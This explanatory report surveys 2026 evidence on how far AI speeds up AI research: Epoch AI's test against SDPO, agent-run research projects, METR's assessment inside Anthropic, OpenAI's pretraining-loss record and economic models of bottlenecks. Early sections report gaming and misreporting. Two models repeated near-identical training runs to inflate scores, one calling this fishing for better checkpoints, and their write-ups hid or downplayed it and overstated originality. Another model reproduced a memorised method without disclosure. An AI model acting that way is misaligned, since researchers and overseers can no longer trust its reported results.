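Epoch AI tested whether AI could produce a new method as good as one people had recently found (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours, 75 times the *TasteVal* budget, and no internet access. They had to invent a post-training technique that improved on a strong existing baseline. Epoch AI compared their gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique neither model had seen.

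Knowing only whether an attempt succeeded gives a model little information about which part of a long answer was wrong. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced SDPO, a method that also uses feedback such as an error message from a failed program. The model rereads its attempt together with the feedback and recalculates the probability of each token. Tokens that are now unlikely point to the mistake, and the model learns from the difference between the original and recalculated probabilities. The method takes little compute because the model does not have to write a second attempt.

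GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and counted only changes the task allowed, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement, according to Owen and Bye.

Both models overstated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs, so that chance would make a useless method look better. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true value. According to the transcripts, both models knew that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeat runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them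 out. Both write-ups also overstated the methods' originality. If people have to check every result, they remain a bottleneck even when AI does all the research. In mathematics, a proof checker can do much of this work, but checking whether a training gain is real requires more experiments.

Epoch AI also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but these appeared to have memorised the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by reproducing part of the paper's method without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the paper, but none of the three models matched the original result. The models therefore had difficulty implementing a known idea as well as finding a new one.

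The comparison was demanding because SDPO is a published success. Many human teams with 3,000 GPU-hours would probably also fail to invent something as good. The test therefore measures how far the models were from one good human result, not how they compare with an average researcher on the same budget. It also covers only one method.

### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could carry out a whole research project. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, they took the central questions of two papers that were under review at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and not yet public. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question. It had $3,000 for AI use, further credit for GPUs, and internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference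 submission.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed research directions close to those in the original papers. They dismissed these ideas after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as findings.

Neither agent was limited by its budget for thinking, since both finished with more than half of their AI credit unspent. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. Dozens of AI reviews pointed out many of the problems that the human graders later raised, and none of the agents' own reviews recommended acceptance. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats, so faster thinking would have produced the same poor papers sooner.

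The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. They had also spent months on their research, while the agents had less than a week. Peer review is also unreliable. Two NeurIPS committees that reviewed the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But the AI-written papers were far from the borderline, and both graders were confident in their decisions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

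### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

These results differ partly because they come from different models. Kirgis and colleagues used Opus 4.8, while the best result on *TasteVal* came from the later Opus 5.5. However, Opus 4.8 was nearly as good as the best experts at choosing experiments in a defined task, with a multiplier of 0.84, and it still could not make substantial progress on an open question.

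A defined task supplies the goal and a way to measure progress, and known techniques are often enough to do well. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 submissions by how original they were. It found adjusted recipes, combinations of published techniques and some modified techniques, but no submission with a component that was new to the literature. A search through about 1,600 more experiments from the best runs found none either. Among the experts' submissions, 20% adjusted a known recipe, 72% combined published techniques and 8% modified a technique, so a model could beat the experts without inventing a method.

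On a hypothetical task, the best combination of known techniques lowers the loss by 10%. One researcher finds it in 20 experiments and another in eight. The second is 2.5 times as efficient, but both end with the same result. A third needs 30 experiments to get an unfamiliar idea to work, but it lowers the loss by 15%. The third researcher looks worst when judged by the compute needed to reach 10%, but is the only one who has found something the others can build on.

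Other tests with a defined goal mostly show gains of the first kind. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an early experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which agents improved the training of a small language model mainly by adjusting settings. In METR's randomised pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people tried to make a training script run faster. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot measured people's time rather than compute, so it doesn't show that the Fable 5 users needed fewer experiments.

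*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 made real innovations in training a small image-recognition model quickly. Earlier models mostly made minor changes, such as shortening the training schedule. Experiments on this task take so little compute that the evaluators ran each solution 200 times to measure its speed and accuracy. AI systems may first learn to invent on tasks like this one, where they can test many ideas with very little compute.

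Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released in November 2026, METR (2026) judged it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR still thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

AI models seem to do much better when they have a clear score. On four of the *TasteVal* tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the data for checking progress from the models. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the experts had been able to see the score. But real research often lacks a reliable score, and designing a good one is part of the work.

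AI also does less well at choosing what to study. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which would work better, so the test measures only agreement with the researchers.

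Better choices among known techniques can still speed up machine learning, because much of the field's progress is incremental. They let researchers make more progress with the same compute, but the gains may shrink as researchers use up the good combinations of techniques. Inventions such as the transformer create new combinations to explore. If AI gets much better only at choosing among known techniques, it could speed up progress for a while and then depend on people for the next major invention.

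### From one chip to thousands

The *TasteVal* tasks use very little compute by the standards of a large laboratory. Reflection used about 4 million chip-hours to pretrain its model Beam, 100,000 times the budget for one *TasteVal* attempt. Even Epoch AI's 3,000 hours are less than a thousandth of Beam's total.

A researcher at a large laboratory has to judge whether a method that works in a small model will still work in a much larger one. TasteVal doesn't test this judgement, because its final score comes from the small task itself. An AI could do very well by finding tricks whose benefit disappears at scale, as the advantage of some optimisers seems to.

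Scoring on TasteVal also usually takes less than ten minutes, and noise is low. A wrong choice wastes a few hours on one chip, and the Researcher can try again. At a large laboratory, a wrong choice can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and nobody can repeat a full training run many times to rule out luck. Models' tendency not to check whether a result is due to chance would do far more harm there.

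Large laboratories also run many experiments in parallel, while TasteVal allows only one at a time. A multiplier of 2 therefore doesn't mean a laboratory could keep its schedule with half as many chips. More chips let a researcher learn more from each round of experiments, while more time allows more rounds. Jaffe and Sherburn think efficiency with parallel compute is probably improving even faster. If so, their three-month doubling time understates progress.

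They also put their trend into two models of AI progress, as an extrapolation rather than a forecast. In the AI Futures Project's model, with one forecaster's settings, better research taste alone produced self-sustaining acceleration in 88% of simulations, up from 51%. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the feedback loop had looked too weak to sustain itself. Adding better choice of experiments made it strong enough for most plausible parameter values, but only if AI ran the entire laboratory. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop could never sustain itself once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Both calculations assume that AI gets better at choosing experiments on one chip at the same rate as it does for the largest models, which no controlled test has measured.

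## Measured acceleration inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Controlled tests on this scale can't measure how much AI speeds up a whole laboratory, where many researchers share thousands of chips. Two publications from November 2026 come closer to measuring this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic from the inside, and OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5.

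### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

For the eleven weeks ending October 29, 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of the benchmark-based Epoch Capabilities Index.

METR found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On the original index, equal gains in score correspond to equal multiples of training compute. If a year's progress used to correspond to 8 times as much compute, a year at twice the pace would correspond to 64 times as much.

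The estimate depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the record of public models alone could also fit a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with progress at the old rate before and after. Adding Anthropic's internal models makes the single-jump explanation hard to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

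The estimate also depends on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, the acceleration would be 1.9. If the true earlier rate was 13.6 points a year, the acceleration would be only 1.4.

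METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how closely performance on them tracks ability in less tidy work. The benchmarks are also becoming too easy for the best models, leaving them little room to score higher, so the index could miss some recent progress.

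### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Applied to the increase from 1 to 1.9, that would mean AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

AI still speeds up this work mainly by assisting human researchers. METR reports that AI cannot yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although some researchers saw early signs of such contributions.

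METR also found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This is its most important finding on whether experiments limit research, but also one of the hardest to check. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR also said that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so even a reader with full access might not have reached the same conclusions.

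Anthropic's own estimates had been moving towards the same figure. In April 2026, it said that AI was well short of doubling its pace. In August, it said in its public risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators.

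The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. To cross it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation must be a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models of July 15 had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold, but that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

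### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. The argument has three steps.

Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose that each year algorithms become four times as efficient and training compute doubles. Together, these gains are equivalent to an eightfold increase in compute. To double the pace of improvement, a year's progress must be equivalent to a 64-fold (8²) increase. If training compute still only doubles, algorithms must become 32 times as efficient. Since 32 is 4<sup>2.5</sup>, algorithmic progress must be 2.5 times as fast. If algorithms and compute had contributed equally at the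 start, algorithmic progress would have to be three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

The second step calculates how much labour a given speedup in algorithmic progress requires. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas function in which labour and research compute matter equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour. Making progress two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times the labour.

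The figures in the table come from the CES formula with equal weights and no additional research compute. They would be higher if thinking were a worse substitute for experiments.

| Pace of algorithmic progress | Labour if *p* = 0 | Labour if *p* = −0.2 | Labour if *p* = −0.4 | Labour if *p* = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times | 4.5 times | 5.2 times | No amount is enough |
| 2.5 times | 6.3 times | 7.7 times | 11 times | No amount is enough |
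| 3 times | 9 times | 12 times | 22 times | No amount is enough |

The last step allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so a laboratory needs more and more labour to keep up its new pace. Suppose research effort normally has to double each year to keep algorithms improving steadily. After four months at 2.5 times the old pace, the laboratory has made ten months of progress. It now needs the effort it would normally have needed six months later, which is about 1.4 times as much. If the extra effort has to come from labour alone, the square-root rule means labour must double, from 6.3 to about 12.5 times.

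Cotra roughly estimates a tenfold serial labour acceleration. She calls the figure very uncertain, but it is close to what Anthropic's staff informally report. She doubts that Anthropic could have matched it by hiring, however many people it added.

### Estimating researchers' speed from their code

Cotra works out how much labour faster progress would require. In July, Kwa instead used what researchers produced to work out how fast research should go, starting with the eightfold rise in the code that each Anthropic contributor merges per day.

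If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and coding and other work combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, eight times as much code makes a researcher 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 2.8 times, as productive. Kwa then applies Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, which makes research and development 2.8<sup>0.55</sup>, or about 1.8 times, as fast. If algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress and training compute grows as before, overall progress would be about 1.5 times as fast.

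The figure of 2.8 hardly changes if coding and other work are complements or substitutes instead, although a similar choice makes a large difference to most forecasts. The figure is stable because Kwa starts from how much code people produced, which reflects both how fast they can write it and how useful they find it.

| Elasticity between coding and other work | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher speed-up |
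|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.8 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.1 times |

When the elasticity is low, extra code helps little without more of the other work, so researchers would move most of their time away from coding. They would produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would also leave them much more time for everything else. When the elasticity is high, researchers would spend nearly all their time coding, so a smaller speed-up per hour would be enough to produce eight times as much code.

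Kwa finds the first row implausible, because Anthropic's researchers surely spend more than 3.5% of their time coding. He concludes that the elasticity is probably at least 0.5. However, this is the elasticity between coding and other work, such as thinking and writing. It doesn't measure how well any of that work can replace experiments.

The argument is weaker where it assumes that eight times as much code is eight times as valuable. AI may write more lines to do the same thing. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers' contributions were very roughly 1.8 times as long when they could use AI. Dividing eight by 1.8 leaves about 4.4 times as much useful code. AI may also speed up the writing of unimportant code more than important code. With both corrections, Kwa's estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1.

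Some of the new code may be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks, which nobody would have written by hand. People may also write code because it has become more fun, whereas the model assumes they divide their time to best advance research. The count also covers Anthropic's contributors in general, some of whom may work on products.

Other considerations suggest a higher estimate. Kwa assumed that AI helps only with coding. If it also made other work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Code per person also rose from 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026, and then to eight times. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much of this rise, because AI already wrote most of the code when it began. His central estimate is about 2.5, though some of his colleagues disagree.

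Both calculations are rough, but 2.5 is far below Cotra's ten. Part of the gap may come from timing, since Kwa's data end in the second quarter and METR's assessment runs to October. AI may help a great deal with work other than coding. Anthropic may also have given its researchers more compute, in which case some of the acceleration would not be due to faster researchers.

### Tadepalli's argument about research compute

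METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in research compute. Tadepalli argues that research compute probably did grow faster, because AI gave Anthropic a strong reason to buy more of it.

With Greenblatt's exponents, the pace of software progress is *L*<sup>0.55</sup>*K*<sup>0.45</sup>. If AI makes researchers four times as productive and *K* stays the same, each additional chip becomes about 2.1 times as valuable, because researchers have more ideas worth testing. If the price of chips hasn't changed, Anthropic should keep buying them until an additional chip is again worth only its price, which in this model happens when *K* has also risen fourfold.

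Labour and compute therefore grow by the same factor, and 55% of their combined effect comes from labour. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI. AI labour then accounts for 44% of the whole acceleration and research compute for 36%. The remaining 20% has other causes.

This would also reduce the labour Anthropic needed. If research compute grew 2.5 times as much as it otherwise would have, 2.5 times the labour would make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast. That matches Kwa's central estimate, although figures this rough could agree by chance.

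The argument depends on the price of additional compute. To expand its research compute, Anthropic has to buy more chips or divert them from training and customers, and both become more expensive the more it takes. Tadepalli calculates that AI would account for 80% of the joint effect only if the cost of an additional unit rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling of research compute. Anthropic would then have made less than a third of the increase that would be best at constant prices. If thinking and experiments are complements, AI's share stays below 75% even when the cost rises fourfold with each doubling. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic was just slow to adjust, because allocating compute is one of a laboratory's most important decisions.

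AI's share would also be larger if labour had a much higher weight, such as 0.9. But laboratories seem to spend more on research compute than on staff. If they spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, labour's weight is below one half, and AI's share is smaller than Tadepalli estimates.

Some interviews support the idea that Anthropic now runs many more experiments. One researcher told METR that they are now limited only by ideas and compute, and no longer by code. But Tadepalli infers the growth of research compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than measuring it. According to You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the company's total spending on compute has grown by an average of about fourfold a year since 2023. That average doesn't show whether research compute began to grow faster after October 2025. If research compute kept growing at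 its old rate, it could explain continued progress but not an acceleration.

Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing how much research compute it used each month. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it names compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. But during METR's visit, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety.

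Part of the disagreement is about what it means for AI to cause an acceleration. Suppose AI multiplies labour by 2.5 and Anthropic responds by multiplying research compute by 2.5. Anthropic would have had no reason to buy the extra compute without the AI, so in that sense AI caused the whole acceleration. Yet if a regulator had prevented the purchase, research would have gone only 1.7 times as fast, rather than 2.5 times. METR's 80% and Tadepalli's 44% could therefore both be right. Tadepalli's way of dividing the credit is more useful for predicting what happens when compute is scarce.

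### What a doubling implies about bottlenecks

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the assessment rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, because AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace without running into one. He changed his view of later bottlenecks only slightly, since he had always found them more plausible. He also notes that algorithms might improve much more slowly if companies could no longer train larger models, because some methods bring large gains only at scale.

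The table of labour requirements supports the first claim. If thinking and experiments have equal weights and *p* is −1, no amount of labour can double algorithmic progress, so a pace of 2.5 would be impossible. Even the manufacturing estimate (*p* = −0.4) allows a pace of 2.5, because its ceiling is 5.7.

But this holds only if research compute stayed on its old trend. When labour and compute both grow 2.5-fold, the CES formula gives a pace of 2.5 whatever the value of *p*. If Tadepalli is right about research compute, Anthropic's record rules out very little, because the company may have avoided the bottleneck by buying more chips. Tadepalli also thinks METR found no bottleneck ahead because Anthropic can keep adding compute for experiments. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips might soon run short.

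Davidson draws a stronger conclusion about how soon AI could fully automate AI research. A moderate rise in capabilities seems to have produced a large gain in research labour, so he now thinks the link from capabilities to research labour in the feedback loop is stronger than he had thought. He adds that anyone who doubts the gain was large must explain the faster progress some other way. If research effort rose less than METR thinks, each unit of effort must have produced more, which would also strengthen the loop.

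### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Anthropic's index depends on a changing set of benchmarks that eventually become too easy for models. OpenAI has published a simpler measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that AI companies track how well their base models predict text. He hopes the measure could help companies agree on common safety rules.

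A base model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its *log-perplexity*, which is the same quantity as pretraining loss, is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. Good prediction is equivalent to good compression, because a program can store a text in less space when it can predict most of the text. OpenAI measured all its models on the same test set, which it took from its own code and kept out of training.

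If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, e raised to minus the loss gives a typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct token.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

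Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. They left OpenAI's latest internal model out of the fit. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead. On a hypothetical curve, loss can never fall below 0.50, and each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the remaining loss above that. Starting from 0.90, three tenfold increases take the loss to 0.82, 0.76 and 0.70. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the last and lowers the loss by less. For loss to fall seven times as fast on such a curve, compute and efficiency together have to grow more than seven times as fast.

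Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as evidence against the common view that pretraining had stopped producing gains. This seems right, but the figure of seven also reflects how slow progress was in the earlier period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, from almost three years earlier. In those years, OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from post-training and teaching models to reason.

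Before that, loss had fallen by 0.08 between GPT-3.5, from 2022, and GPT-4, released in March 2023. That took at most 15 months, so loss fell by at least 0.064 a year. The recent rate is at most about 2.4 times that. A comparison between two models is weak evidence, but a sevenfold acceleration looks less extraordinary if pretraining had barely been improving beforehand.

The measurements could also be misleading. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and it may not have corrected for this. Suppose the old method divides a file into 1,000 tokens and a model has an average loss of 0.91 per token. If the new method divides the same file into 950 longer tokens, an equally good model has an average loss of 0.96 per token. Without a correction, the change would hide some of the real progress in that period and exaggerate the later acceleration. OpenAI also acknowledges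 that the test set is small, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. Newer models may also have trained on code more similar to the test set, which would lower their loss on it more than on other text.

### Why the loss might have fallen faster

OpenAI's spending on compute has grown about threefold a year. Steady growth would not make loss fall faster, but a change in how OpenAI used the compute could. If OpenAI had kept its pretraining runs about the same size for three years and then scaled them up to match the growth in spending, the runs would suddenly have become 27 times as large. GPT-4.5 had reached a lower loss by being larger.

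METR's confidence that training compute did not drive the acceleration applies only to Anthropic. At OpenAI, compute remains a possible explanation.

**Better data.** Epoch AI suggests that most software progress may come from better data rather than new algorithms. Data could be especially important here because the test set contains only code. A company that collected or generated much more good code would score better on this measure even if its methods stayed the same.

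While its models were still small, OpenAI may have found methods that, like the transformer, help more at larger scale. Their full benefit would then have appeared only when it trained larger models. The improvement would have come from both compute and methods, and loss figures alone aren't enough to tell how much each contributed.

**Help from AI.** AI probably did not start the acceleration at OpenAI, although the company's researchers used it far more in 2026 than before. Loss began to fall faster with a model from around February 2026, and OpenAI must have chosen that model's training method some months earlier, when its AI tools were much weaker. AI could have contributed more to later models. Similarly, METR thinks that other factors probably mattered at Anthropic in late 2025 and that AI became the main cause later.

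Readers could separate these causes only if OpenAI published the training compute of each model. If loss had fallen just as fast at constant compute, better data and methods would explain the decline. It would also help to know how much of the work on data and methods AI had done.

### Why loss is not capability

Loss doesn't measure anything that happens after pretraining, so a sevenfold acceleration in loss doesn't mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. Measured by loss, OpenAI made almost no progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its models learned to reason at length and became much better at mathematics and programming. OpenAI notes that reasoning step by step does not lower a model's perplexity.

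A small change in loss can also matter a great deal. Between GPT-4 and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, the typical probability of the correct token rose only from 40% to 47%. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked about the chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's expectation for a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 therefore extrapolates a pattern people recognised only in hindsight. At the recent rate, loss would take five to six months to fall from 0.76 to that range.

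We also can't compare the companies on this measure, because loss depends on the test set and on how each company divides text into tokens. OpenAI's 7.1 and Anthropic's 1.9 are ratios of different quantities, so they don't imply that OpenAI has accelerated more.

### Whether pretraining could have an avalanche

Pachocki also writes that a wave of fundamental advances in pretraining, similar to the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. Such a wave would severely test the idea that the need for experiments holds machine learning back, because pretraining depends on experiments more than any other part of the field does.

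Several things support the forecast. Mathematics had a backlog of problems that better models were suddenly able to solve, and machine learning has a similar backlog of published methods that nobody has tuned properly or tried in every combination. AI has recently become much better at choosing experiments among known techniques, and OpenAI's next models will probably be stronger than those that produced the mathematical results. Some machine learning research is mathematics, such as deriving how settings should change with a model's size. OpenAI can also see its unreleased models, which outsiders cannot.

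However, an AI company has to spend compute on tests that a mathematician doesn't need. Suppose AI proposed 4,000 changes to a pretraining method, about as many as the open problems OpenAI gave its model in October. Suppose also that the company tested them on progressively larger models, that a tenth passed each round, and that the compute for each test grew with the square of model size. The table uses model sizes in roughly the same proportions as the ladder of tests for Beam.

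| Size of test model, relative to final model | Compute per test, relative to final run | Changes tested | Total compute, in final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 0.017% | 4,000 | 0.7 |
| 5.7% | 0.32% | 400 | 1.3 |
| 26% | 6.8% | 40 | 2.7 |

The whole programme would take about 4.7 times as much compute as one final training run. A large company could afford this, since OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute in 2024 as on its final runs. But Reflection got little useful signal from its smallest models. If a large company had to skip the round of tests on the smallest models and start with the middle size, the total would rise to about 40 final runs. If it had to test all 4,000 changes on the largest test model, the total would be about 270 final runs.

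So the forecast depends heavily on how much AI can learn from small models or rule out by thinking. Epoch AI's example of what small tests can miss is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs while it runs. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major problem, so its benefits were not obvious. It became an important improvement as models grew. An AI system might have predicted this by calculating memory use, without training a large model. It is harder to predict how a change will affect what a model learns.

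The results of such a search are also less independent than theorems. Mathematicians can accept each proof separately, but training improvements have to work together in one model, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the benefits of different improvements often overlap.

Testing takes time as well as compute. Even if the three rounds took only six weeks in total, a final run as long as GPT-4's would add three months. AI could produce hundreds of promising methods in small models within weeks, but a company could complete only two or three full cycles of testing and training a year.

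Current models are also better at combining known techniques than at inventing new ones. Pachocki is forecasting fundamental advances, so models would have to get better at inventing. Smaller improvements in 2027 would require less capable AI, and they could still lower the loss considerably if enough of them worked together at full scale.

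## What researchers and forecasters report

Researchers can report fairly reliably what holds up their own work, which benchmark scores and loss curves don't record. They are less reliable on how much faster AI has made them, because they have to compare their actual progress with what they imagine it would have been without AI. Forecasts are more uncertain still, but anyone can check them against later events, and can already begin to do so for some from 2024 and 2025.

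### Five researchers and 900 times the labour

In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each person at their company. Each copy had that person's skills and thought 30 times as fast, giving the company 900 times as much cognitive labour. In this scenario, compute for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate, and the company had enough extra chips to run the copies. Forethought published the answers a year later.

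The researchers estimated that AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times faster, and stressed how unsure they were. In the CES formula with equal weights, 900 times the labour makes research twice as fast if *p* is −1, about 5 times as fast at −0.4, about 10 times at −0.2, and 30 times at 0. The estimates are therefore consistent with most of the disputed values of *p*. They come from only five people, whom the interviewers found through their professional contacts. Forethought thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress.

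Each researcher recalled a project that had taken at least a month and considered how much sooner the copies would have finished it. Designing experiments, coding them and analysing the results would take less time, but running the experiments would take as long as before. Most of the five therefore named running time as the main constraint. One listed many parts of a model's training that researchers could still improve, from number formats to the choice of data, but said that testing each change would take compute.

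They disagreed about how much a company could gain by choosing experiments better. One thought that many people already choose well and that random variation in results limits further improvement. Another suspected that a small share of experiments produces most of the value, in which case AI researchers might run many more of the valuable ones. The evidence fits the second view better, at least on small tasks. In *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with less than half the compute.

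The researchers expected small experiments to benefit more than large ones. Coding takes up much of the time in a small experiment, while a team usually removes most of the bugs from a large one by running it at a smaller scale first. Consistent with this, an Anthropic researcher told METR in 2026 that ideas and compute limit them, but code no longer does. The researchers also warned that small experiments can mislead. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers works for GPT-3 but might not improve the much smaller GPT-2.

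One researcher predicted that a company with abundant AI labour would use much of it to get more compute, for instance by having AI agents do paid work. Tadepalli thinks something similar has already happened at Anthropic.

The lowest estimate, that 900 times the labour would only double the pace, now looks too low. METR found that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, although Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes that model as far from able to replace its research scientists and engineers. Cotra puts the gain in labour at about tenfold. If the lowest estimate were right, a tenfold gain should have produced noticeably less than a doubling. Someone who still holds that estimate could answer that Anthropic also increased its research compute faster than before. The highest estimate remains untested.

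### People as the bottleneck

The imaginary company had no human employees, so the interviews could not reveal how human attention limits work that people still direct. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August, AI agents working interactively with staff logged six hours for every hour an employee worked. They conclude that human attention now limits what the agents can produce. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Many have started building tools to track the agents instead.

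*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions occur because an agent is waiting for a person, and that the median Anthropic employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. The 80% covers sessions across the company, including sales and legal work. A delay in a session also need not delay a research project, since an agent may wait an hour for an answer while the experiment it started runs for two weeks.

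A company whose agents mostly wait for people can go faster without more chips by letting the agents make more decisions themselves. If experiments were already the main limit, the same change would mostly lengthen the queue for compute. The current pace may therefore reflect a shortage of human attention that better AI could relieve, and the limit from experiments may still be ahead.

### How productive Anthropic's staff say they are

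Anthropic has asked its employees several times how much more productive AI makes them. In an early survey, they reported using Claude in 60% of their work and a productivity gain of 50%. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, by the writer Benjamin Todd, cites two later estimates of the productivity multiplier, a median of 2 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and an average of 4 for Claude Mythos Preview. By the autumn, according to Cotra, staff were informally reporting a multiplier of about 12.

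The last column of the table converts each figure into a pace of overall AI progress, using Greenblatt's estimates for labour and algorithms and assuming that training and research compute keep growing as before.

| Model in use | Reported gain in productivity | Implied pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 2 times | 1.3 times |
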